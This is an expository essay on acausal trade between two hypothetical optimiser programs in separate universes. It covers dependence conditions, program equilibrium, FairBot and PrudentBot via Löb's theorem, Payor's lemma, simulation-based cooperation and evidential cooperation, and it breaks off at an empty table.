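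The symmetry argument also assumes that the agents face mirror-image problems. Suppose T's agent is misplaced 90% of the time and S's agent only 5%. If both agents traded, T's score would fall from 0.19 to 0.15, because T's agent would often give and rarely receive. S's score would rise from about 0.96 to 1.85, but T's agent would have no reason to trade even if the two choices were certain to match.

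A common objection is that an agent could let its partner commit and then back out at the last moment. The wiki article replies that a sufficiently intelligent partner would predict this too, which is right if the prediction covers everything the agent will do, including any late change of plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about intentions that others can see, since they have little reason to expect a player to carry out an intention if the player would profit from ignoring it. Programs are better placed than people here because a deterministic program cannot depart from its code, so the partner only has to work out what the code does.

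### The condition under which trading pays

Trading raises T's expected score only if S's choice depends strongly enough on T's. Let x be the probability that S's agent trades given that T's agent trades, and y the probability that it trades given that T's agent doesn't. T's agent expects 0.50 + 0.50x from trading and 0.55 + 0.50y from not trading, so trading is better if the dependence, r = x − y, is greater than 0.1.

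In most Prisoner's Dilemmas, r alone doesn't determine whether cooperating is better than defecting. Suppose the payoffs are $5, $3, $1 and nothing, and the partner cooperates with probability x if one cooperates and y if one defects, so that r = x − y. Cooperating is then worth 3x dollars on average, and defecting 1 + 4y. If the partner never cooperates with defectors, r must exceed about 0.33 for cooperating to be better. If it cooperates with 30% of them, r must exceed about 0.43, because there is more to gain by exploiting it. This complication doesn't arise for T and S because they play an exchange game, where a gift is worth the same to the recipient whether or not it gives anything back.

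Four more quantities make the condition general. Let q be the probability that the partner exists (and no longer S's program, as in Fox's formula). Let m_T and m_S be the probabilities that T's and S's agents are misplaced. Let c be what T loses when its misplaced agent gives a world away, and b what T gains when S's agent does so. The policy costs T an average of m_T × c, whether or not anyone responds. It brings a return only if the partner exists, is misplaced and trades because of the dependence. Trading therefore pays for T if

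q × r × m_S × b > m_T × c.

With equal chances of misplacement and c/b = 0.1, the condition is simply that q × r exceeds 0.1.

Leslie's imperfect replica is a case that passes. It matches his choices 92% of the time, so if it errs equally often in both directions, x is 0.92, y is 0.08 and r is 0.84. Even if there is only a 50% chance that such a partner exists, q × r is 0.42, and trading raises T's expected score by 0.16.

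Now suppose the partner matches T's agent only 55% of the time and again has an even chance of existing. Then r is 0.10 and q × r is 0.05, so trading lowers T's expected score by 0.025. T's agent would break even only if the partner were certain to exist.

The threshold of 0.1 also depends on how badly the worlds suit their agents. In the earlier example with worlds of (2, 8) and (8, 2), a misplaced agent gave up 2.64 and received 6.06, so q × r would have to exceed 0.44. In the balanced worlds of (5, 5), each agent gave up 1.97 of what it could produce at home and received 3.03 from elsewhere under the division in the table, so q × r would have to exceed 0.65. Trade based on complementary tastes therefore brings only modest gains and also requires a much more dependable partner.

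The other agent, S, must gain too, and its condition has the two chances of misplacement swapped. If c/b is 0.1 for both agents and q × r is 1, neither agent may be misplaced more than ten times as often as the other. If q × r is 0.2, the limit falls to twice as often. Wealth matters in the same way. According to the wiki article, the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger, which here means that b must be larger than c, all else being equal.

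Treutlein derives a condition of the same form for many agents. He weights the benefit from each kind of partner by the probability that it exists and the probability that its decision procedure is similar enough for the choices to be correlated. He also includes a cost that the formula above omits. Agents with T's values may exist elsewhere, and if their choices are correlated too, they all make the same sacrifice.

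In one of his examples, an agent can produce 3 units for its own values, or 2 for its own and 2 for the other type's. The only other agent is equally likely to be of either type. If all choices are certain to match, cooperating gives an expected 4 and defecting 4.5, because cooperating loses the agent 1 for certain and another 1 if the other agent is of the same type. With ten others, cooperating gives 22 and defecting 18. The agent's own sacrifice is now a small part of the total, and the result depends mainly on how common each type is.

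The condition applies to a policy that an agent, or the search that writes its program, chooses before knowing where the agent will start. An agent that weighs the options only after discovering it is misplaced has to count the full loss, since m_T is now 1. If S's agent still has an even chance of being misplaced, q × r must exceed 0.2 instead of 0.1.

### What kind of dependence counts?

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use a quantity much like r to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Game theorists usually treat players as opaque, meaning that if one player switches strategy, the others carry on as before. A translucent player believes that others may detect the switch, perhaps because they can sense guilt. In the 2014 version of the paper, a player who meant to cooperate but decides to defect expects that, with probability α, another player will notice and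 defect too. For T's agent, defecting would gain 0.05 and lose α × 0.50 on average, so it should trade if α exceeds 0.1. If α is zero, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

T's agent may also be unsure whether any link exists. Buhler's *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* sets up the calculation for general payoffs, using the probability of each of Bob's moves given Alice's move. If T's agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the two choices must match, and otherwise treats them as independent, then r is 0.3.

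In Capraro and Halpern's model, the first player can influence the second, who notices something the first does. T's and S's agents cannot influence each other, and causal decision theorists think this settles the question. They use the probability that S's agent would trade if T's agent did, instead of the probability that it trades given that T's agent does. Since neither choice can affect the other, the probability they use is the same whatever T's agent does, so for them r is always zero and the condition is never met.

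A small example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a designer writes both programs and tosses one coin to decide whether both will trade or neither will. Over many such pairs, the traders average 1.00 and the others 0.55, so optimisers that trade score higher. But anyone who could rewrite only T's program after the toss would gain 0.05 by stopping it from trading.

Both claims are true, and the dispute is over which of the two situations an agent is in when it decides. Lewis would compare its decision to the later rewriting, while Hofstadter and Drescher would compare it to the toss. The comparison to the toss is easier to accept if the two agents run the same reasoning than if they merely tend to behave alike. They might often agree for some other reason, for example because designers who favour generous programs are common in both worlds. T's agent would then have less reason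 to think that its decision makes a difference.

### The cost of finding and checking a partner

So far, c has included only what T's agent could have produced in the world it gives away. A trading program may also have to search for possible partners, predict what they will do and make its own behaviour easy to predict. All of this uses time and space that could have served T.

Suppose a trading program spends 5% of every world on this work, even when the program turns out not to be misplaced. T then loses an average of 0.025 in its own agent's time-rich worlds, on top of the 0.05 it already gave up, which is equivalent to raising c from 0.10 to 0.15. S's agent has the same overhead, so it can offer T only 95% of a time-rich world, which lowers b to 0.95. The threshold for q × r rises from 0.10 to about 0.16. If the overhead reaches 45% of every world, trading no longer gives T a net gain,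 even with a partner that is certain to exist and match.

It would be much less wasteful to do the work only after finding out that the world is the wrong one. T's agent would then use resources it was about to give away, so the overhead would reduce S's gain rather than add to T's loss. With an overhead of 5% on both sides, the threshold rises only to about 0.105. But T's agent has little time for such work in a space-rich world.

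## How could a commitment to run the other agent be proven?

Trading raises T's score only if S's agent is sufficiently more likely to trade when T's agent does. Two agents with no contact can't check this by watching each other, but they might be able to prove it if each knows the other's complete source code. What S's program would do in a time-rich world then follows mathematically from its code, so T's agent can reason about it from a space-rich world.

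### Matching the text of the partner's program

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) describes the pair of programs Moshe Tennenholtz used to introduce program equilibrium in 2004. Each program reads the other's code, cooperates if it finds exactly the text its designer expected, and defects otherwise. If both players submit these programs, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, so that no two could simulate each other forever. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had described much the same idea in the 1980s.

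Tennenholtz also proved that, with text matching, any outcome the players could reach by independent choices, including random ones, can be an equilibrium if each player does better than the worst the other could impose. For T and S, the worst is the 0.55 that each scores when its partner never trades. A great many bargains meet this condition, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

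T's and S's programs pursue different goals, so they can't be exact copies. Their designers could leave the utility function out of the comparison, or give each program a description of the other's exact text. But the designers would still have to agree on every other character, which is impossible in separate universes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that two text-matching programs defect against each other if they encode the same logic with different numbering schemes. Levine (2026) adds in *Math for AI safety* that a difference in formatting is enough to make them defect. A list of acceptable texts would help only with partners the designer had foreseen.

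T's agent has no stake in how S's code is spelled. It needs to know what that code would do with a time-rich world.

### A program that looks for a proof

T's program could follow these instructions instead:

1. If this world is time-rich, pursue T.
2. If it is space-rich, look through every proof of up to N characters for one showing that S's program, started in a time-rich world, would run T's program there.
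3. If there is such a proof, run S's program here.
4. If there isn't, use this world for T.

S's program is the mirror image. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the general version of this program FairBot.

A proof here is a finite series of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a program can check it. The usual axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. They can be used to reason about programs because a program, and every step of its run, can be encoded as a number. T's program also has to refer to its own text, because what S's program does depends on that text. It can do this by quining, a standard technique that lets a program reproduce its own source code.

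If the axioms prove only true statements, T's agent never gives its world to a partner that would have kept its own, so T never gets the lone trader's score of 0.50. If two such programs do trade, they are in equilibrium. If T's program were replaced with one that keeps its world, S's program would have no proof, and T's score would fall from 1.00 to 0.55.

Whether they do trade is much less obvious. T's program trades only if it can prove that S's program trades, which happens only if S's program can prove that T's program trades, and so on. The instructions seem consistent both with both programs trading and with both refusing.

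### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 that settles this question. The notation □X means "X has a proof". Löb's theorem is that if Peano arithmetic proves □X → X ("if X has a proof, then X is true"), then it also proves X.

Arithmetic can't prove □X → X for every X, even though it may seem obvious that anything with a proof is true. If arithmetic could do this, Löb's theorem would give every statement a proof. If X is 0 = 1, for example, proving □X → X amounts to proving that arithmetic never leads to this contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof unless arithmetic is contradictory. Levine notes that Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's.

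The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then X". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → X has a proof, because it is equivalent to ψ. So does □ψ, because anyone can verify a proof once it exists. Together these give a proof of X.
2. Arithmetic can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □X.
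3. By assumption it also proves □X → X. It therefore proves □ψ → X.
4. But that is just ψ, so arithmetic has proved ψ, and hence □ψ as well. From □ψ and □ψ → X, it proves X.

### Why both agents trade

Let A be the statement "T's program, in a space-rich world, runs S's program", and let B be "S's program, in a time-rich world, runs T's program". Ignoring the limit N for now, anyone who reads the two programs can see that A is equivalent to □B, and B to □A. Mutual trade follows in four steps:

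1. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
2. □A implies B, and □B implies A.
3. Therefore □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.

Each program's search therefore succeeds, and both agents trade. Bárász, Christiano and their colleagues published this derivation in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself. They then give a version that treats the two players as distinct programs. This is the version that fits T and S, because it never assumes that the programs are alike or take the same action. The programs may even use different axioms, as long as both sets include a common core strong enough for the proof.

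Both programs trade, rather than both refusing, because each trades if it finds a proof that the other trades. Suppose both designers had instead written a more trusting rule: trade unless there is a proof that the partner would refuse to trade. Then "not A" is equivalent to □(not B), and "not B" to □(not A), so the same four steps prove that neither agent trades. Whether the agents both trade or both refuse therefore depends on the exact wording of their rule, not on symmetry alone.

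### Partners that would have given anyway

The conditional program also trades if S's agent gives its world away to everyone, although T would gain 0.05 by refusing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a stricter program, PrudentBot, that refuses such an agent. It trades only if it also finds a proof that its partner would refuse a program that never trades.

The additional proof needs one more axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. S's conditional program refuses a program that never trades only because its search for a proof fails. Showing that the search will fail requires the assumption that arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods, which arithmetic can't establish by itself. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot trades with itself and with FairBot and refuses unconditional traders. Within the class of programs that the paper studies, a program can't trade with FairBot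 and refuse unconditional traders without considering how its partner would treat a third program, because any program that considers only how its partner would treat it, and trades with FairBot, must trade with unconditional traders too.

It isn't ungrateful to refuse a generous partner whose generosity doesn't depend on a prediction of what the other agent will do. The paper illustrates this with the common cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it doesn't. Nobody thinks the host should infect friends in return, since the virus would behave the same way whatever the host was predicted to do.

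### A search that has to stop

The wiki article assumes unlimited computing power, and the four-step derivation relies on unlimited searches. But without a limit, a T's agent that meets an untrustworthy partner would search forever and never reach its fourth instruction. The limit N prevents this, but it is then unclear whether the argument still works, because a program that proves what its partner will prove about what it will prove might seem to need a longer proof than any limit allows.

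Critch (2016; published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019) used a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length to show that two copies of the bounded FairBot cooperate once the limit on proof length is large enough. This avoids an infinite regress because a proof can refer to the outcome of a search without writing out every step of it.

Nobody knows how large is large enough. Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of X might need, given a proof of □X → X with k symbols. He asks for a bound that grows no faster than a power of k, with explicit constants. He also mentions a "repaired cooperation argument" for Critch's programs, but it can't yield a number until someone verifies a technical condition for a specific proof system. The bounded result is therefore less settled than the unbounded one.

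Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked games between bounded programs of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). Where an outcome depends on the open question about proof length, they state that dependence as an explicit assumption in their theorem. So T's designer can be fairly confident that some limit would suffice, but can't work out which.

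### What the search costs in a world short of time

Brute-force search is far too slow, since an alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 10¹⁴⁸ strings of 100 characters. S's misplaced agent is at least in a suitable world for this search, because it has plenty of time and needs memory for only one candidate proof at a time. T's agent has many memory cells but few steps. It can use some of that space to search faster by having different processors check different candidates at once, but a trillion processors checking one candidate each would cover only the strings of eight characters.

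Whether the trade happens depends on the agent with less time, so S's abundant time doesn't make up for T's lack of it. If a space-rich world ends before T's agent finishes searching, T's agent never runs S's program there, and A is false. If S's program takes this deadline into account, it will find no proof of A and will keep its own world.

T's program can reduce the computation needed by trying the four-step argument first, which may succeed almost at once with a partner of the right kind. The derivation allows this because it requires only that the search find a proof if there is one within the limit, regardless of the order in which it checks candidates. The search takes longest when the partner won't trade, because T's program has to rule out every candidate before it gives up.

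The Cobb–Douglas functions used earlier show how unequal the losses can be. Suppose a misplaced agent spends one unit of time on its search, in a world of (2, 8) if it is T's agent or (8, 2) if it is S's.

| Searching agent | Proof found: what the partner gets | No proof: what the agent achieves for itself |
|---|---|---|
| T's agent at (2, 8) | 5.28 instead of 6.06 | 1.52 instead of 2.64 |
| S's agent at (8, 2) | 5.45 instead of 6.06 | 2.57 instead of 2.64 |

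The partner loses 10–13% when a search succeeds, whichever agent does the searching. But when a search fails, T loses 43% of what it could have achieved in that world, while S loses only about 3%. T's program should therefore stop searching much sooner than S's.

Some programs don't need to search for proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* studies "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what is provable about how their partner acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. For any two modal agents, a short calculation gives the outcome, and two of the paper's authors wrote software that does it. In round zero, the calculation treats every proof search as successful. In each later round, it counts a search as successful only if the statement to be proven was true in all earlier rounds. It stops when the answers no longer change.

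Two conditional traders trade in round zero and again in round one, so the outcome is trade. If S's program never trades, T's program trades in round zero, but its search fails in round one and it keeps its world from then on. Checking these two rounds replaces a search through 10¹⁴⁸ candidates.

T's agent can use this method only after confirming from S's code that S's program belongs to the class. S's program must also be able to prove that T's shortcut gives the same answer as a full search, which makes S's proof longer. A designer who knows the partner's code before the program starts is well placed to do both tasks. Most of the reasoning could then take place outside the time-poor world, leaving T's agent little to do there except identify which world it is in.

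### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a lemma that gives a shorter proof of mutual trade than Löb's theorem does. Let E be the statement that both agents trade. If arithmetic proves □(□E → E) → E, then by the lemma it also proves E. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets □E → E as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will.

Each agent's rule is now to trade if it can prove that the pair is trustworthy in this sense. Both will then trade if the pair is provably trustworthy, which is the premise the lemma needs. The proof is brief:

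1. If E is true, then □E → E is true as well, whatever □E may be.
2. So a proof of E gives a proof of □E → E.
3. By the premise, a proof of □E → E is enough to make E true. Steps 2 and 3 together establish □E → E.
4. That statement now has a proof, so by the premise E is true.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* states the result for three agents and estimates that the proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The shorter proof needs no auxiliary sentence like ψ. The difference in length could matter a great deal to T's agent, because the number of candidates in a brute-force search grows exponentially with proof length. Cutting a proof from 90 characters to 30 would reduce the number of candidates by a factor of more than 10⁸⁸. A program that has Löb's theorem as a built-in rule would save much less, because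 it doesn't have to prove the theorem.

Under the new rule, T's agent still keeps its world if its partner never trades. E is then provably false, so proving □E → E would require proving that E has no proof, which a consistent proof system cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Payor's lemma may also work better under uncertainty. As *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains, an agent can consider its beliefs about a statement very reliable without thinking the statement likely, so Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* presents a consistent system in which a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma holds, with □ meaning that the agent's confidence exceeds some threshold. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can also fail when the agents' proof systems differ in strength, particularly if each agent searches for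 the action with the best provable consequences instead of following a fixed rule like FairBot's.

This is promising for agents that can rarely be certain of anything, but the rule requires E to be defined in advance. In the example, the meaning of "both agents trade" is clear because the setup has only one trade. *Comparing Payor & Löb* leaves open how to turn the lemma into a general procedure for agents that must also work out what cooperation would consist of.

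### Running the partner's program to see what it does

T's agent could also simulate S's program in an imaginary time-rich world and copy whatever it does. But if S's program does the same, each will simulate the other simulating it, without end, and neither will ever decide.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that escapes this regress. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that, with a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its partner. Otherwise, it simulates its partner and copies its action. When two of these programs interact, they create a chain of simulations that ends when one program cooperates without simulating. Every program above it copies that choice, so the two always cooperate. If both use the same ε, the chain contains 1/ε programs on average, which is 20 if ε is 0.05.

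A partner that never trades will receive T's world with probability ε. S's program likewise trades with probability ε if T's program doesn't, and for certain if it does, so the dependence r is 1 − ε. With the payoffs used earlier, trading is worthwhile if r exceeds 0.1, which means ε must be below 0.9. If T's agent has little time, it could set ε at 0.5. The average chain would then contain only two programs, and trading would still be well worthwhile, but the agent would give its world away half the time to partners that never trade.

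An agent can simulate its partner without understanding the partner's code. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas one can just run it. But T's agent has to simulate how S's program would behave in a time-rich world, where the program can think for a very long time before deciding, and T's agent doesn't have that time. Unlike a proof, a simulation generally can't establish the result of a long computation without repeating every step. S's designer would therefore have to make the part of the program that decides whether to trade run very quickly.

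Oesterheld's program also doesn't extend easily to three or more agents. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random depth. A program that draws zero acts without simulating the others. Any other program simulates its partners using altered random numbers that give them a smaller depth than its own.

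If all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, these simulations can sustain any feasible outcome that gives all players strictly more than the worst payoff the others could impose on them. Without a shared sequence, they can't do this in every game, but they can when each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. T and S have additive utility of this kind, so they don't need a common source of randomness, even if they are in separate universes.

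### When thinking time reduces the payoff

In Fortnow's version of the game, a program's payoff shrinks the longer it runs. A program that takes t steps receives only δᵗ times its payoff, where δ is slightly less than one, and a program that never halts gets nothing. He suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for present technology. A billion steps would then reduce the payoff by 0.1%, and a trillion would reduce it by 63%. If mutual trade gives T 1.00 and immediate refusal gives it 0.55, deliberation is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than about 600 billion steps.

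Since a program that runs forever now lowers its own payoff, Fortnow can drop Tennenholtz's ban on loops. He proves that if δ is close enough to one, program equilibria can get arbitrarily close to a wide range of outcomes, including plans in which the players coordinate their random choices. His programs still recognise each other by their text, so the players must still agree on every character. If the text doesn't match, the programs simulate their opponent and choose the action that hurts it most.

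When computing time reduces an agent's payoff, its side has an incentive to use a simpler program. Suppose S's program trades with any partner that provably trades. T's side could then replace its conditional program with one that always trades, and get the same bargain without spending time on a proof search. S's side would do best against this new program by keeping its world, so cooperation would break down. Fortnow's text-matching programs prevent this by refusing to cooperate with any program whose text has been changed, even harmlessly. PrudentBot also prevents it, because it refuses to trade with unconditional traders.

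The temptation to skip the search is weaker for a misplaced agent than for Fortnow's players, whose thinking always lowers their own payoffs. If T's agent searches only in a space-rich world and then hands that world over, the search uses time that would have gone to S, so T saves nothing by skipping it. The temptation returns if the agent checks its partner in every world before finding out where it is.

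### What a proof covers

A proof about an agent's code can establish what the agent would do in situations that never arise, which no observation of the agent could. Suppose T's agent could watch S's agent in a space-rich world. S's agent would be pursuing S there, as it should under any policy, so watching it would not reveal whether it would give up a time-rich world. The proof covers the time-rich case too, just as a programmer can prove that a sorting program works for lists that nobody will ever give it. It can also cover the whole run, including any later attempt by the program to rewrite itself or take the world back.

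But B is a conditional statement, and it can be true even if S's agent never starts in a time-rich world. In the condition for profitable trade, q × r × m_S × b > m_T × c, a proof can raise the dependence r to one, but it doesn't change q, the probability that the partner exists, or m_S, the probability that the partner is misplaced. If both sides had an even chance of being misplaced and c/b were 0.1, T's agent could have a flawless proof and still lose by trading with a partner that had only a 5% chance of existing.

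The proof also guarantees only what its statement literally requires. If the statement is "S's program runs T's program", S's program could satisfy it by running T's program for a single step and then switching it off. Levine mentions the same kind of failure in software for proving inequalities, where a correct proof may establish a weaker statement than the user intended. The two programs should therefore specify the share of time and memory to be handed over, how long the partner may keep it, and that nothing will interfere with it. In the worlds of (2, 8) and (8, 2), T's agent gives up 2.64 and receives 6.06 from a complete handover. If S's program provably handed over only 40% of its time and space, T would receive 2.42 and would have done better to refuse.

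Even a precise statement has to correspond to the world. If S's agent has to hand over matter and energy rather than a processor and memory, a theorem about its code can't guarantee that its machinery works or that it will recognise when it is in a time-rich universe.

Duclaux and colleagues also explicitly assume a sound proof system, meaning one that proves only true statements. If T's program used contradictory axioms, it could prove anything and would give its world to every partner. This is a remote worry with Peano arithmetic, but a more serious one with a program that adds powerful axioms to find shorter proofs.

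Finally, S's agent may not run the code that T's agent has studied. Someone could have altered the program, or the hardware could make errors, and a proof about the original code would still be valid. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* asks whether its theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answers "no, not yet", mainly because its players exchange their source code with perfect reliability. Agents that can't interact can't exchange code at all, so T's agent would have to work out for itself what S's program is likely to be.

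## What if neither agent can inspect the other?

Without a description of S's program, T's agent can't prove anything about it and has to infer everything about its partner from general knowledge, such as how physics works, what kinds of agent tend to arise and how they make decisions. Whether trading pays depends mostly on its estimates of q, the probability that the partner exists, and r, the dependence of the partner's choice on its own. Since it can't prove that r is above zero, it needs some other reason to think so.

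### Four ways to predict a partner

The LessWrong wiki article lists four ways an agent might predict a partner it has never met. It may know or guess the partner's code. It may know that the two agents' code is the same or similar, so that its own reasoning roughly simulates the partner's. It may simulate the partner or work out the partner's behaviour analytically. Or it may know only that the partner is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function and a use for resources.

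An agent that knows another agent's code can prove things about its behaviour, but an isolated agent would have to guess the code first. If T's agent thinks there is a 1% chance that S's designer chose a particular program, even a flawless proof about that program has, by its own estimate, only a 1% chance of applying to S's agent.

Reasoning from similarity requires less detail about the other agent. Suppose the same search method produced both programs, one for T and one for S. T's agent can ask what it would do if it had S's utility function and started in a time-rich world, and expect S's agent to ask the same question with the roles reversed. That could make r high even if T's agent doesn't know the text of S's program. It would not raise q, because the resemblance is not evidence that anyone ever ran the search for S.

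An agent with enough computing power could estimate q by simulating many possible histories and counting how often they produce an optimiser for S in a time-rich world. The post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that traders would have good reason to do this. Simulating a world shortly before its civilisation can lock in deals would be especially informative, because it would show who later holds power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Even someone who ran such a simulation for entertainment could sell that information to traders.

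Simulated histories are informative about r only if the agents in them try to predict agents like T's. A partner that doesn't consider what T's agent would do will behave the same way whatever T's agent decides. Long simulations are also harder for T's misplaced agent because it has little time.

The fourth way gives T's agent the least evidence. Fox suggests that a superintelligence might infer that others exist, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so agents will tend to acquire it. This is a reason to expect powerful optimisers in general, but T's agent needs to know how many of them value space. The inference doesn't determine r either, because for two powerful optimisers in mirror-image positions, both trading and both refusing are consistent outcomes.

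### Correlation in place of proof

Evidential cooperation in large worlds relies on similarity between agents and needs no proof. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in 2017, originally calling it "multiverse-wide cooperation via superrationality". Treutlein's first premise is that the universe is probably so large that it contains vast numbers of civilisations that can never affect one another. His second is that some of their members are so similar to us that our choices are evidence about theirs. Many of these agents have different goals, so everyone could gain if each pursued a mixture of all their goals. An agent that decides to help the others gets evidence that they are helping it.

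Oesterheld thought this could matter to people as well as programs. For example, someone who campaigns for their own values gets evidence that others elsewhere are campaigning for different ones, and these efforts may cancel out.

Agents engaged in evidential cooperation don't check on each other. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a collection of answers to common questions and objections, contrasts this with classic acausal trade, in which an agent usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating. It also suggests that learning a lot about a partner helps in classic trade but hurts in evidential cooperation, though it says the reason is unclear.

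One explanation is that learning how S's agent decides can be useful to T's agent, because it may show that their decisions are correlated, whereas learning what S's agent has decided removes the reason to cooperate. Once T's agent is certain that S's agent has traded, for example, its own choice can't be further evidence about that, so r falls to zero.

An agent can also be helped by a different agent from the one it helps. Suppose there is a third utility function, and T's agent can help only S, S's agent can help only the third function, and the third agent can help only T. No two of them can trade, but all three face a choice between keeping their resources and giving them away. If they decide alike, all three give and all three receive. Much longer circles would work the same way.

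A large population makes cooperation possible even when each individual link is very weak. Suppose 1,000 of S's agents are misplaced, and that T loses 0.1 by giving a world away and S gains 1, as in the earlier payoff table. If T's agent deciding to trade makes each of them 0.001 more likely to trade, T gains an expected 1 from them and gives up 0.1. With a single partner, that increase in probability, r, would have to exceed 0.1 for T to gain overall.

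But other T's agents may exist too, and their sacrifices also reduce T. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, all misplaced. If they are also 0.001 more likely to trade, the total cost rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and trading still pays. If they are 0.01 more likely, it rises to 1.1, and trading no longer pays. In general, with r_S and r_T for the two kinds of dependence and n_S and n_T for the numbers of agents, trading pays if

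r_S × n_S × b > (1 + r_T × n_T) × c.

When the populations are very large, the 1 hardly matters. If they are also equal in size, the condition becomes r_S/r_T > c/b. The links can then be arbitrarily weak, as long as T's agent isn't more than about ten times as strongly linked to agents that share its goal as to agents that don't.

### Should a correlation count as a reason?

Causal decision theorists reject this whole calculation because for them r_S and r_T are both zero. Adding more partners that T's agent can't affect gives it no more reason to act.

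Their case is easiest to see by imagining a friend who wants T to be as high as possible and can see into both worlds. Whether S's agent is running T's program or keeping its world, she will advise T's misplaced agent to keep its own world and collect the extra 0.1. T's agent therefore knows what she would recommend, and it seems perverse to do the opposite merely because she isn't there to say it.

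A commenter on a web forum raised a similar worry in March 2026. In their example, someone leaves an apple in a certain spot, believing that the heirs of an ancient civilisation will donate fifty dollars to charity in return. If the heirs check for the apple, it simply causes the donation. If they can't check, they will make the same choice whether or not the apple is there, so leaving it seems pointless. The commenter saw only one way around this, which was for the heirs' prediction to depend somehow on what the person actually does.

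The argument for evidential reasoning is strongest when the two agents run the same deterministic decision routine on mirror-image inputs, because then either both trade or both refuse. If the friend sees S's agent trading, she can infer that T's agent will trade too, so advising T's agent to keep its world would be recommending something she knows won't happen. In this case, two misplaced agents get 1 each if they reason evidentially and 0.1 each if they reason causally.

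A causal theorist would reply that each evidential agent did well because its partner was generous, and that its own generosity still left it 0.1 worse off. In Newcomb's Problem, a causal theorist can at least endorse binding oneself before the prediction, since this causes the predictor to fill the box. Agents in separate universes don't have this option, because rewriting T's program never changes anything in S's world, however early it happens. A designer who counts only causal effects would therefore never write a trading program for T.

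Treutlein mentions that some variants of causal decision theory also recommend cooperating with an identical program. Spohn, whose dependency equilibria Treutlein uses, explains correlated choices by earlier contact between the players, which acts as a common cause. But agents in separate universes may have had no earlier contact. Treutlein suggests that the dependence between them is logical, like the link between two calculators that work out the same sum, or that their similarity can itself be seen as an abstract common cause.

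Even if correlations do count, the strength of this one is hard to estimate, because T's agent makes its choice only once and never sees the result. S's agent might assign a quite different value to r, and no experiment could show which of them is right. In Treutlein's model, all the players share the same beliefs about how their actions are related, an assumption he considers too restrictive unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings their beliefs together.

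### Beliefs about who else exists

In Treutlein's model, each agent has a type, which describes its values and its situation. An agent of type t assigns a probability p(t′ | t) to any given other agent being of type t′. Because utility is additive, what it expects is the sum of what it produces for itself and what the others produce for it:

EU_t = u_t,t + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u_t′,t

Here n is the number of agents, and u_t′,t is what an agent of type t′ produces for type t. When n is very large, the first term is negligible, so the total depends almost entirely on beliefs about the other agents.

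If an agent doesn't know which types are common, its own existence is some evidence that its type is common. T's agent and S's agent therefore each assign less probability to the other than an outsider would, which reduces the gains each can expect from trade. An agent that was sure all others shared its type would expect no gains.

Treutlein also divides each type into cooperators, whose decisions are linked, and others, whose decisions are independent of theirs. In a very large population, having a small share of cooperators in every type doesn't weaken the case for trade, because gains and losses shrink together. The balance between them changes only if T's agent suspects that optimisers for S are less likely than optimisers for T to reason as it does.

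### The double decrease

The condition for profitable trade applies to all-or-nothing trade, in which a misplaced agent either gives away its whole world or keeps it. An agent that can choose how much to give should give less when it is less confident of a return. Its partner does the same, so doubt reduces the gains twice. Treutlein credits Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease".

Suppose that helping S becomes steadily more expensive. Once T's agent has raised S by x, raising it slightly further costs T at a rate of x per unit. The total cost of raising S by x is then x²/2, the area under a straight line. S's agent is in the same position, and each assigns probability q to the other's existence. If the two agents will certainly give the same amount x, each expects a net gain of

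q × x − x²/2.

Each agent's expected net gain is largest at x = q, where the marginal cost of helping equals the probability that anyone exists to return the favour. Each agent therefore gives q, at a cost of q²/2, and receives q in return with probability q, which is worth q² on average. Its expected net gain is q²/2.

The table compares this with a constant cost of 0.1 for each unit given, up to a limit of one unit.

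| q | Rising cost: each gives | Rising cost: net gain | Constant cost: each gives | Constant cost: net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
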